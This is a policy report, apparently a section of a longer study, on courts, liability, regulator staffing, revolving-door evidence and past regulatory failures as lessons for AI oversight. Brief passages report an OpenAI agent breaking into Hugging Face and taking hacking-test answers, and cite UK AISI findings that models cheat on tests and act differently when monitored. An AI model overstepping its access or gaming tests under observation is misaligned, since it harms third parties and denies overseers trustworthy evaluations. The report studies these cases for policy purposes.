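*The Rise of the Regulatory State* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2003) argues that large companies may find it easier to subvert courts than regulators. In its model, a company escapes a penalty whenever that costs less than paying it, perhaps through bribes, political influence or much better lawyers than the victim can afford. Lawsuits punish rare accidents, so the damages have to be enormous to change a company's behaviour, which makes it worth spending a lot to escape them. A regulator can punish a missing precaution before any accident happens, so it can rely on much smaller fines.

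In the example above, damages must exceed $6 billion to make the $30 million precaution worthwhile. If an inspector would catch a company without the precaution half the time, a fine of just over $60 million would be enough. If the company could escape either penalty for $500 million, it would pay to escape the damages but not the fine, so only the inspector could make it take the precaution. If escape cost just $20 million, the company would pay to escape either penalty, so neither would work.

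Glaeser and Shleifer use this argument to explain why the United States turned from lawsuits to regulators as companies grew in the early twentieth century. In a 2001 version of the paper, they add that courts are especially vulnerable where wealth and political power are very unequal. A bereaved family suing one of the world's richest companies faces that kind of inequality.

Their conclusion depends on the cost of influencing each institution. A company that could win over the regulator for $50 million would escape the fine as well. This could happen if one official controls the agency and the president can fire that official at will. Juries and life-tenured judges might cost far more to influence, but many states elect their judges, and most of the recent AI lawsuits are in state courts. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* replies to Shleifer that both courts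 and regulators can be biased or subverted, so neither is always better. That seems right, so the claim that courts are harder to capture needs evidence about particular courts and agencies.

### The lawsuits against AI companies

OpenAI faced 13 new lawsuits in two days in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general, from Arizona to West Virginia, sued on October 14. They accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims about harmful products, which they say encouraged violence and suicide and gave dangerous medical advice, among other harms. Florida had sued over similar concerns in June, so courts in nine states will consider many of the same claims in parallel.

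The private suits mostly concern harm to individuals. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents some of the plaintiffs, blames OpenAI's negligence for the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reported on parents who say the chatbot designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the medication that was keeping her alive. Older cases better show how long such suits take.

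| Case | When the harm happened | When the suit began | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a 14-year-old user of Character.AI, a chatbot company | February 2024 | October 2024 | Agreement to settle in January 2026, terms private |
| Authors against Anthropic over pirated books | 2021–2022 | August 2024 | $1.5 billion settlement in September 2025 |
| States against Meta over children's use of social media | Over several years | October 2023 | Settlement in August 2026 |
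| Eight states against OpenAI | Various | October 2026 | Undecided |

Nearly two years passed between the teenager's death and the agreement to settle. That is quick for a lawsuit, but OpenAI and its competitors release new models every few months, so a court will usually judge a model that the developer has already replaced. The threat of damages can still influence how developers build the next model, but a lawsuit rarely stops a dangerous model in time to prevent harm.

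Discovery has made hidden evidence public in some of these cases. The authors' suit revealed that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. Filings in a related case that school districts brought against Meta described a 2020 study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed and lonely. The filings allege that Meta halted the research and kept it quiet, while Meta says the study's method was flawed. The public learned about the study five years after it took place. Settling before trial can keep such evidence private permanently, because the company may never have to show its records in open court.

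The authors also had an advantage that victims of an unsafe model lack. American copyright law lets a court award up to $150,000 for each work that someone deliberately copies, even if the owner can't prove any loss. Anthropic had millions of books in its files, so it faced potentially ruinous damages. No similar law sets damages for releasing a dangerous model that happens to hurt nobody.

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face shows the limits of lawsuits. According to Porcaro, OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its own AI agent was responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Hugging Face couldn't have sued without identifying the culprit. Even now, a court might award only small damages for an incident that revealed a serious danger, because the agent reportedly took little more than the answers to a hacking test. The states' suits do mention the break-in, and Iowa has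 made OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents a separate claim.

Lawsuits also work poorly for harm spread across many people. If a model's bad tax advice costs each of a million people $20, none of them has a good reason to hire a lawyer. A class action, in which one suit represents everyone affected, can help, and so can a suit by a state attorney general. But voters elect the attorneys general in all eight states that sued in October. When victims depend on these officials to bring a case, politics again influences which harms reach court.

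Courts may be unable to enforce judgments against some potential defendants. For example, an American court can order a Chinese developer to pay for damage done with a model whose weights anyone can download, but it may not be able to collect the money.

### How courts handle technical evidence

Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), federal judges have had to check whether an expert's method is reliable before a jury hears it. They may ask whether anyone has tested the method, how often it gives wrong answers and whether other specialists accept it. Many judges aren't well prepared for this. *Asking the Gatekeepers*, a 2001 survey of 400 state judges by Sophia Gatowski and colleagues, found that only about one in twenty clearly understood what it means for a scientific claim to be falsifiable or for a method to have an error rate.

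Lawsuits over silicone breast implants showed that courts can get far ahead of the science. In 1994 manufacturers agreed to pay more than $4 billion to women who blamed the implants for diseases affecting the whole body, and the largest manufacturer, Dow Corning, filed for bankruptcy the next year. A federal judge then appointed four neutral scientists to review the evidence, and in 1998 they reported that it didn't show that implants caused these diseases. Courts can get good technical advice, but in this case it came after the bankruptcy.

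AI cases will be harder in some ways. UK AISI has found that models sometimes cheat on tests and behave differently when monitored, so a developer's lawyers could challenge almost any test of its model as unreliable. Victims of a biological attack might have to prove that the attacker would have failed without the model's help. Ordinary chatbot cases are easier because the conversation leaves a written record.

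The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, makes liability cases easier to prove for products that go on sale from December 9, 2026. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, the court can also presume that the product was defective or caused the harm, as long as the victim shows that this is likely. The company then has to prove otherwise. Victims therefore have less need to understand the model, but some developers may have to pay for harm they didn't cause.

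### The liability rules in the SAFE AI Act

The December 2026 draft of the SAFE AI Act combines liability with regulation. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A third party is someone other than the developer and its customer, such as a company whose network an AI agent breaks into.

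This rule would suit the Hugging Face case well, because OpenAI had not meant its agent to attack the site. If the final text makes the liability strict, Hugging Face could sue without first proving what a careful developer would have done. The rule fits deliberate misuse less well. When a criminal uses a model to write an attack, the criminal intends the result but the developer doesn't, and courts could spend years deciding whose intention counts.

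Combining evaluation with liability follows Shavell's advice. Evaluators could stop some harms that no developer could pay for, while liability would give developers a reason to address risks the evaluators missed. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt models almost immediately.

Other proposals in Congress would expand liability. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported that Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, senators from both parties want makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for misuse. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, explained that a separate Senate draft would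 create a duty of care requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that companies were taking reasonable steps.

### What *Loper Bright* changed

Judges will have a large say in AI oversight even if Congress assigns it to a regulator. For 40 years after its 1984 *Chevron* decision, the Supreme Court required federal courts to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law it administered, even if the judge would have read the law differently. The Court ended this requirement in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what an unclear law means.

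Suppose that Congress requires testing for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a developer uses another model to write its training material. The law might apply only if the other model's operations count toward the total. Under *Chevron*, a judge would have had to accept the regulator's answer to that question if it was reasonable. Now a judge can respect the regulator's experience but doesn't have to accept its answer.

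Supporters of the decision say that interpreting laws is the job of judges, and that agencies shouldn't decide how far their own powers reach. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that many unclear laws raise technical questions, such as when a chain of amino acids counts as a protein, which affects how the FDA regulates a drug. The Court had illustrated her point the day before the ruling, when its opinion in an air pollution case repeatedly said "nitrous oxide", which is laughing gas, instead of "nitrogen oxides", and it had to correct the text.

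The ruling has limits. Courts still generally defer to an agency's findings of fact, such as whether a model can break into a network. Congress can also explicitly give an agency discretion. If a law lets the commerce secretary block models that pose "an unacceptable risk", a judge may decide what "unacceptable" means. If the wording is instead "a risk that the secretary finds unacceptable", the judge will mostly check whether the secretary stayed within the law and gave good reasons. The ruling also covers only federal agencies, so New York's courts can follow their own rules when reviewing DIGIT's decisions.

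Public opinion doesn't affect this division of power. A federal AI regulator that everyone trusted could still lose an argument about what the law means to a judge who has never tested a model. Judges didn't gain this power because people trust them more, since public confidence in the Supreme Court is low. Technical credibility can still help the regulator in court, because judges may give weight to a careful and consistent interpretation. But *Loper Bright* and *Trump v. Slaughter* together leave the head of a federal AI regulator with less protection from the president and less authority in front of a judge.

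## Can governments hire and keep people who can test frontier models?

Under any of the four approaches, governments need people who understand frontier models, if only to interpret other people's tests. These people can earn far more at the companies they would be checking. Britain has hired about a hundred of them anyway. The European Union has been slower to hire, and the United States has a small, strong team with no vacancies.

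### Staff and money in London, Brussels and Washington

| | UK AISI | EU AI Office | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | £66 million a year, with another £120 million announced in October 2026 | €46.5 million, as reported in 2025 | $10 million a year, plus a temporary loan |
| Staff | About 250 in August 2025, some 90 of them technical | Over 140 in 2026, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit | Less than a third of UK AISI's |
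| Pay for technical staff | Mostly £65,000–£145,000 | About $55,000–$120,000, lightly taxed | Up to about $195,000 on the normal federal scale |
| Who can apply for technical jobs | Almost any nationality | EU citizens | US citizens |
| Latest news on hiring | Inviting expressions of interest | About 40 new posts expected in 2027 | No team hiring in September 2026 |

The UK's AI Security Institute supplements the civil service's low salaries with an allowance. Its *Expression of Interest*, a notice for research scientists and engineers, offers £145,000 at the top level, of which £74,605 is base salary and £70,395 is a "technical allowance". The institute pays pension contributions of 28.97% on the base salary only. The job is outside the pay framework that the civil service normally uses for technology specialists. The government can therefore almost double a tester's pay without raising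 other civil servants' pay.

The institute can also sponsor visas for technical recruits, which matters because many experts in the field work outside their home country. Security vetting is a bigger obstacle. The two lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A new arrival could start testing a model's general hacking skills but might have to wait years to see the most secret intelligence about hackers.

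The EU AI Office has more legal power than UK AISI but less freedom to hire. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in September 2025 that rigid pay scales made it hard to attract people from companies. Hiring took several months, and some applicants accepted other jobs while they waited. Recruits had to be EU citizens, and the office faced pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. The AI safety unit still had no head. At least two of the office's staff had moved to UK AISI that year, though one of the safety unit's early recruits had come from UK AISI.

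The EU AI Office has grown since then. The Commission told a member of the European Parliament who doubted that the EU could enforce its rules that most of the 40 or more people in the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. When the office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together had 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The 40 extra posts would bring the total to about 111. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice had wanted 100 in the safety unit alone.

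The Commission also uses experts it can't hire. A scientific panel of 60 independent specialists advises the office and can prompt it to investigate by sending a "qualified alert" about a model that may pose a risk across the EU. Panel members keep their other jobs, so low official salaries and slow recruitment matter less. But they must be independent of AI developers, which rules out many of the people who know the newest models best. Part-time advisers also can't replace staff who work on a model every day.

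CAISI has the least money of the three. Its budget is $10 million a year, which ABC News put at about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British budget at almost six times CAISI's, because it counts the loan that brings CAISI's funding this year to about $15 million. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that a technical employee costs the centre about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 technical employees, with almost nothing left for computing.

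Transformer describes CAISI's staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who used to run the OpenAI team that worked on making language models behave as intended. But CAISI has struggled to keep a leader. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that Fall left in July after three months, and that the White House had removed Fall's predecessor within days. Alms (2025) reported that the wider federal government also lost AI experts in 2025 whom the Biden administration had recruited.

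CAISI's careers page, updated on September 30, 2026, lists six teams, from cyber to chemistry and biology, and none of them is hiring. Low pay therefore can't be the whole explanation for CAISI's size, since there are no open jobs for candidates to turn down.

Congress may give the centre more money. IFP estimates that a minimal version would need $26 million a year, and one that could do everything the administration has asked of it would need $84 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration has requested $28 million for the 2027 financial year, which would pay for little more than the minimal version. A House bill would provide $20 million, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

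### What the laboratories pay and what a test costs

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) compares base pay for senior technical staff in Europe and at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models.

| Employer | Base pay for technical staff |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–$109,000 |
| UK AISI | $126,000–$175,000 |
| METR | $200,000–$340,000 |
| European offices of leading AI companies | $241,000–$422,000, with some jobs above $724,000 |

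The company figures come from websites where employees report their own pay, so they are rough. They also leave out shares, which can be worth more than the salary.

A government could afford to close much of the gap in base pay. Giving 100 testers an extra $250,000 each would cost $25 million a year, or about £19 million, less than a third of UK AISI's regular budget. But if also matching the shares companies give their staff took $1 million per tester, the bill would exceed the institute's entire regular budget. Public bodies will therefore keep relying on people who will take less money for other reasons. UK AISI's job notice gives some good ones, including early access to several companies' models and freedom from "product pressure".

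Computing costs less than people in most estimates. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran AI agents 21,730 times, using nine models and nine sets of tasks, for about $40,000. That would pay a METR engineer at the bottom of the pay range for ten weeks. IFP sets compute at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, or just under $6 million of its $84 million budget.

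An oversight body still needs somewhere safe to run its tests. UK AISI has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. Gardhouse and colleagues found no clear plan for how the EU AI Office would get the computing power it needs, and they warn that commercial cloud services may be poorly suited to attacking a powerful model in tests or storing sensitive data.

### Ways around ordinary hiring rules

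Governments have had this problem before, with bankers, doctors and engineers, and have several legal ways to deal with it.

The most obvious way to hire and keep these experts is a special pay scale. Congress let US bank regulators set their own salaries in 1989, but it left the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market, on the ordinary federal scale. Around a third of the SEC's staff left between 1998 and 2000, and Congress gave it similar freedom in 2002. A draft bill summarised by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan would let CAISI pay critical technical experts above the federal scale. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, already has a special power to hire such experts, which a Senate bill would extend through 2035, according to Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*.

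Direct hiring lets an agency choose a qualified person without the usual public competition. The Food and Drug Administration has been able to hire scientists this way since 2016, and can also pay them more. But even expedited federal hiring routinely takes three to six months, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025). A top secret clearance can take more than a year.

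Some agencies deliberately hire people for only a few years. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, usually appoints its programme managers for three to five years, so they arrive with fresh knowledge and leave before it is out of date. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wants testers to come to CAISI for similar "tours of duty". Fellowships offer fixed terms to people earlier in their careers. Since 1951 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has trained young doctors and scientists as disease investigators for two years at a time, and many have stayed in public health. Fixed terms suit AI because skills date so quickly, but a tester who knows that the job ends in three years will be thinking about the next employer from the start.

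A secondment is a loan of staff by another employer, which usually keeps the job open and may keep paying part of the salary. Britain's Takeover Panel, which has supervised company takeovers since 1968, borrows many of its staff from banks and law firms. UK AISI's notice also mentions secondments. American agencies can borrow academics under a 1970 law, and the National Science Foundation has long done so, but the law excludes for-profit companies. CAISI could therefore borrow a professor but not an engineer from Google. This denies the government a lot of expertise, but it also prevents a developer from lending it a tester who expects to return to the developer's payroll.

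The last option is to hire contractors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has bought technical analysis from the Energy Department's laboratories for decades. When the department planned to apply for a licence to bury nuclear waste, its laboratories helped prepare the application. The commission needed advisers who weren't working for the applicant, so in 1987 it set up a separate research centre in Texas. Governments that hire AI testing firms face a similar problem, because many of these firms also work for the developers.

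### Studies of the revolving door

Many government testers will eventually leave for the industry, whichever of these tools a government uses. Economists have studied whether the prospect of an industry job makes regulators more lenient.

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses public CVs to trace the careers of American bank regulators. More of them left for private jobs when the economy was booming. Over time they also stayed for shorter periods, and this decline was sharpest among the best educated. AI oversight bodies hire highly educated people during an AI boom, so they should expect to struggle to keep them.

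The economists then compared these moves with how strictly regulators enforced the rules in each state. Movement in both directions was higher when enforcement was strict. If regulators were trading leniency for jobs, more of them should have left for banks when enforcement was weak. A likely explanation for the pattern is that strict enforcement makes knowledge of the rules more valuable to banks. This creates a different temptation for regulators, to raise their own market value by making the rules complicated. But the data can't show how any particular regulator treated a future employer.

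In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. Some of the lawyers later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC. These lawyers tended to recover a larger share of investors' losses than the others, and their cases were more likely to name the chief executive and to be accompanied by criminal proceedings. Their cases should have ended more leniently if they had been currying favour with future employers. The researchers did find some signs of leniency in the SEC's Washington office.

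Patent examiners, by contrast, appear to have favored potential employers. They decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and many later join law firms that file applications for inventors. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that examiners granted roughly 13% to 18% more patents to the firms that later hired them. They were also more generous to other firms that might have hired them, and the effect was strongest in years when firms were recruiting. Other inventors cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests that the examiners were approving weaker inventions rather than just recognizing which firms had strong ones.

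These findings are compatible because a future employer may want either skill or favours. An SEC lawyer argues a few large cases against people who might later offer a job, so a weak performance would hurt the lawyer's prospects. A patent examiner makes many small decisions with a lot of discretion, and few people besides the firm that benefits will notice a generous one.

Finding a new way to break a model's safeguards is like winning a case, since it shows the skill that developers pay for. Deciding whether the repaired safeguards are good enough is more like examining a patent. Suppose that moving to a developer would bring an AI tester an extra £200,000 a year for five years, or £1 million in all. If impressive findings raise the chance of an offer from 20% to 30%, they increase the tester's expected earnings by £100,000. If a harsh verdict on the same developer's safeguards lowers the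 chance from 20% to 10%, it costs the tester the same expected amount. The prospect of a job offer can therefore encourage testers to look harder for flaws but also to judge safeguards too leniently.

In one way, AI testers may face more temptation than SEC lawyers, who could join many firms, none of which was the defendant. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and a tester is likely to have judged most of them. None of the three studies covers AI, so it is uncertain how much this matters.

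### Recruiting from the companies

A recruit who has trained a frontier model knows which internal records to ask for and which results look suspiciously good. UK AISI has recruited from OpenAI and Google, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, left Google DeepMind to join.

Such careers look most suspicious when public and private roles overlap. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the minister for AI about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford had accepted a role at Anthropic and planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what checks the government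 had made. She didn't accuse Clifford of impropriety in the letter, and ARIA doesn't oversee AI companies. A similar overlap at a testing body would be much more serious, because the public would have reason to question every report on that company's models.

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. A body can publish its testers' past employers, any shares they still hold and any job negotiations, and name who worked on each report. Outsiders can then look for a pattern, as the economists did with patents. But disclosure doesn't remove the conflict of interest, and readers who learn that a tester used to work for the developer may trust the report less.

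Divestment, or selling shares in the companies concerned, removes a direct financial interest. It can be very expensive for people from AI developers, who often hold shares or options they can't easily sell. The Institute for Law & AI points out that it is especially unappealing to someone joining the government for a short time. An engineer who sold $2 million of shares that later doubled in value would miss a $2 million gain, which is more than a decade of a tester's salary. The alternative is recusal, where the engineer does no work involving their former employer. Because there are so few frontier developers, that could remove a fifth or more of the job, including the part the engineer knows best.

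Cooling-off periods make people wait before they take certain jobs. In the US government, some of these restrictions apply only to officials paid above a threshold. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2022) found that salaries cluster just below that threshold. It estimates that, at the agencies where industry jobs are most attractive, about a third of regulators gave up roughly 5% of their potential pay to avoid the restrictions. A broad ban on working for AI developers could therefore deter many good recruits. It would also weaken the incentive to do impressive work. In the earlier example, a one-year ban would cut the value of moving to a developer from £1 million to £800,000, so impressive findings and leniency would each be worth a fifth less.

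A narrower ban does less damage to recruitment. The senior examiner of a large American bank can't work for that bank for a year after leaving the regulator, but can join a competitor. A similar rule for AI would stop a company from quickly hiring a tester as a reward for clearing its model, while leaving the tester free to use the same skills elsewhere. The company could still offer the tester a job a year later, so the oversight body could have a second tester, with no prospect of a job there, review each decision to clear a model.

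## How agencies have gained and lost technical credibility

An agency can employ excellent specialists and still lose credibility, because its managers may not listen to them. The records of four older regulators show how this happens and how an agency can earn credibility. They are the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Britain's Food Standards Agency, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the US Minerals Management Service. Long-running polls about their technical skill are scarce, so the best measures of their credibility are mostly other people's actions, such as whether insurers paid for a drug that the FDA had approved.

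### Thalidomide and the FDA's most famous refusal

In September 1960 the drug company Richardson-Merrell asked the FDA for permission to sell thalidomide, a German sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. People believed it had no side effects, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency only a month before. Clarke points out in *50 Years Ago* that Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved the drug, so her review should have been easy.

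A new drug could go on sale automatically if the FDA didn't object within 60 days. Kelsey and two colleagues thought the evidence was weak, so they told the company several times that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Early in 1961 Kelsey read in a British medical journal that some long-term users had nerve damage. She then asked for proof that the drug was safe in pregnancy, which the company didn't have. Its staff contacted Kelsey and her superiors about 50 times to press for approval, but her superiors backed her.

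Kelsey held thalidomide back because Richardson-Merrell hadn't shown that it was safe. She didn't yet know that it caused birth defects. A German doctor made that connection in November 1961, and the company withdrew its application the following March. The case is therefore better evidence of sound procedure than of foresight. It also involved some luck, since a reviewer who delays every drug will eventually delay a very harmful one.

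Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* puts the number of births affected by thalidomide in the United States at about 17, compared with more than 10,000 worldwide. Some of the mothers had obtained the drug abroad, but doctors had also handed out samples. Those samples exposed a weakness in the FDA's oversight, because the company could distribute them for research without the agency's permission.

The public learned about Kelsey from the Washington Post in July 1962. A bill to strengthen drug regulation had been struggling in Congress, but by October both houses had unanimously passed a tougher version. According to The University of Chicago Magazine's *Keeping watch*, the new law required companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe. It also ended automatic approval and tightened control over trials. Legislators were reacting to pictures of injured children as well as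 to the FDA's performance, but they chose to give the agency more power, as Carpenter's theory of reputation would predict.

### What deadlines did to drug reviews

The new powers made the FDA slower. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year had fallen by more than half since the law passed. By the late 1980s people with AIDS were protesting outside the agency because they expected to die before it finished its reviews. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency promised to meet deadlines.

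KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average FDA review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. By 2008 the agency was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs.

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested whether this speed led to more safety problems. Approvals bunched in the last two months before a deadline. Drugs approved in those months had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later needing the FDA's strongest warning, compared with drugs approved at other times. Reviewers short of time may have stopped asking questions too early. Difficult drugs also take longer to review, which could produce the same pattern, but the comparison group included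 drugs approved after the deadline, and many of the hardest cases should have been among those.

These estimates are rough because few drugs leave the market for safety reasons. The true figure behind the 5.5 could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA officials replied that the researchers had some dates wrong and that the pattern was not statistically significant in the agency's own data. The researchers corrected their errors and maintained that drugs approved just before a deadline still had more safety problems. The deadlines probably did some harm, though how much is uncertain, and patients also benefited from getting useful drugs more than a year earlier.

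### The approval of aducanumab

In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because independent monitors had concluded that it was unlikely to work. The FDA approved it in June 2021. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022) describes what happened in between, based on more than 500,000 pages of documents read by staff of the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce.

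Two months after the trials stopped, Biogen's head of research discussed the data with the director of the FDA's neuroscience office at a conference. The agency and the company then formed a working group. Over the next year they had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges. The real total is unknown because the FDA didn't keep a clear record.

The FDA and Biogen also wrote a joint briefing paper for the agency's outside advisers. FDA staff asked Biogen to take a paragraph the agency had drafted and put it in the company's own section. An adviser could easily have mistaken it for the company's independent view.

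The FDA had people who could see what was wrong with the evidence for Biogen's Alzheimer's drug. Its statisticians warned that the results were inconsistent. None of its outside advisers voted to recommend ordinary approval, and on April 7, 2021, a council of the agency's own experts also viewed it unfavourably. Three weeks later, the FDA told Biogen that it was considering "accelerated approval" instead. Under that standard, Biogen needed to show only that the drug reduced plaque in the brain, which might predict a benefit to patients. The agency then approved the drug for everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although Biogen had tested it only in people at the early stages.

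Frequent meetings between a regulator and a company don't prove capture on their own. Patients had few other treatments, and the FDA's internal review concluded that the agency's contacts with Biogen before the advisers met were appropriate, though unusually close. But the review also concluded that writing a joint paper with Biogen was a mistake, because parts of the agency strongly disagreed with each other. The neuroscience office had started writing it before settling the matter with its colleagues.

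Insurers didn't accept the FDA's verdict on Aduhelm. Becker's Hospital Review's *Federal investigation blames FDA, Biogen for Aduhelm scandal* reports that insurers, including Medicare, the public programme for older Americans, refused to cover the drug. Biogen had forecast sales of up to $18 billion a year but sold about $3 million worth in 2021, and it abandoned the drug in 2024. The initial price of $56,000 a year and the risk of brain swelling also deterred people, so doubt about the FDA's verdict doesn't fully explain the low sales.

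The damage doesn't seem to have spread to all of the FDA's later decisions. In 2023 outside advisers unanimously supported a similar drug, lecanemab, which had clearer trial results. The agency gave it full approval, and Medicare agreed to cover it.

### Mad cow disease and the Food Standards Agency

British vets identified a fatal brain disease in cattle in 1986. The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food was largely responsible for protecting people from it, but was also supposed to help farmers prosper. In 1989 a group of scientists told the government that the risk to humans was remote, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if they were wrong. Ministers repeated the reassurance much more than the warning, and in 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his small daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras.

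In March 1996 the British government announced that BSE, or mad cow disease, had probably spread to people. It has killed 178 people in Britain. A public inquiry under Lord Phillips reported in October 2000 that ministers hadn't lied, because they had believed the risk was remote. But they had been so worried about causing panic that they gave people too little warning of the uncertainty. The inquiry concluded that the "campaign of reassurance was a mistake", and that people felt betrayed when the truth came out. It also criticised delays and poor enforcement of the rules meant to keep infected tissue out of food.

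The Food Standards Agency opened in April 2000 with no responsibility for the success of farming. No minister runs it from day to day. Its board makes decisions at public meetings, and the law lets it publish its advice to ministers, so the public can see when ministers ignore it.

The agency soon had to decide whether to relax a well-known ban that had kept meat from cattle over 30 months old out of the food supply since 1996. After an open review, its board concluded in 2003 that testing older cattle could safely replace the ban. Ministers eventually agreed, and meat from older cattle returned to sale in November 2005 without much public alarm. The public accepted the agency's reassurance on the subject that had ruined the ministry's reputation, though the agency's task was easier because the disease had almost disappeared from British herds by then.

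The agency's *Food and You 2* survey measures belief more directly. In 2020, roughly three quarters of people who knew something about the agency trusted it to make sure food was safe and honestly described. By late 2023, about seven in ten did. The survey started too late to compare the agency with the old ministry, and these figures exclude people who know nothing about the agency.

Despite its openness, the agency could still miss problems. In January 2013 Ireland's food regulator announced that it had found horse meat in beefburgers, some of them on sale in Britain. The British agency hadn't been looking for it. In 2010 the government had moved responsibility for most food labelling in England to another department, and official reviews later found that this had caused confusion about who was in charge.

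### Boeing employees who worked for the FAA

For more than 50 years, the FAA has let manufacturers' employees do some of its checking, and regulators in other countries do the same. Boeing's engineers know their aircraft better than any official, and the FAA could never afford to hire as many of its own. The Boeing employees who did this checking were called authorised representatives. Boeing paid them, but they were supposed to judge the aircraft as the FAA would.

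This system failed on the 737 MAX, a new version of an airliner that the FAA had first certified in 1967. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that a programme set up in 2005 had weakened the link between the representatives and the agency. Before then, company engineers who did FAA work had regular contact with the officials who supervised it. Under the new programme, Boeing chose and managed the representatives, and its managers stood between them and the FAA.

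The FAA's Boeing office had about 45 staff to oversee 1,500 representatives. Only 24 of the staff were engineers, six of them senior. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing, or 32%. By November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91 tasks, or 87%.

The most important of these tasks concerned MCAS, new software that could push the aircraft's nose down without any command from the pilots. Boeing let it act on the reading of a single sensor, so one faulty part could set it off. The FAA missed several chances to learn how dangerous this was:

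- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS came on unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds.
- In 2013 Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system, because calling it a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training. An authorised representative went along with this.
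- In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Within hours it asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign.
- Later in 2016 a representative asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS came on repeatedly. Boeing made small adjustments, and nobody passed the concern on to the FAA.

At least four representatives knew about the simulator result, but no rule required them to report it, and they had reasons to keep quiet. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the representatives who replied had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The congressional staff, drawing on an international review, concluded that the FAA's specialists would probably have spotted the danger if they had known the details of MCAS.

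Even when the specialists knew about a safety issue, FAA managers sometimes overruled them. The managers sided with Boeing on at least two other issues, the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection.

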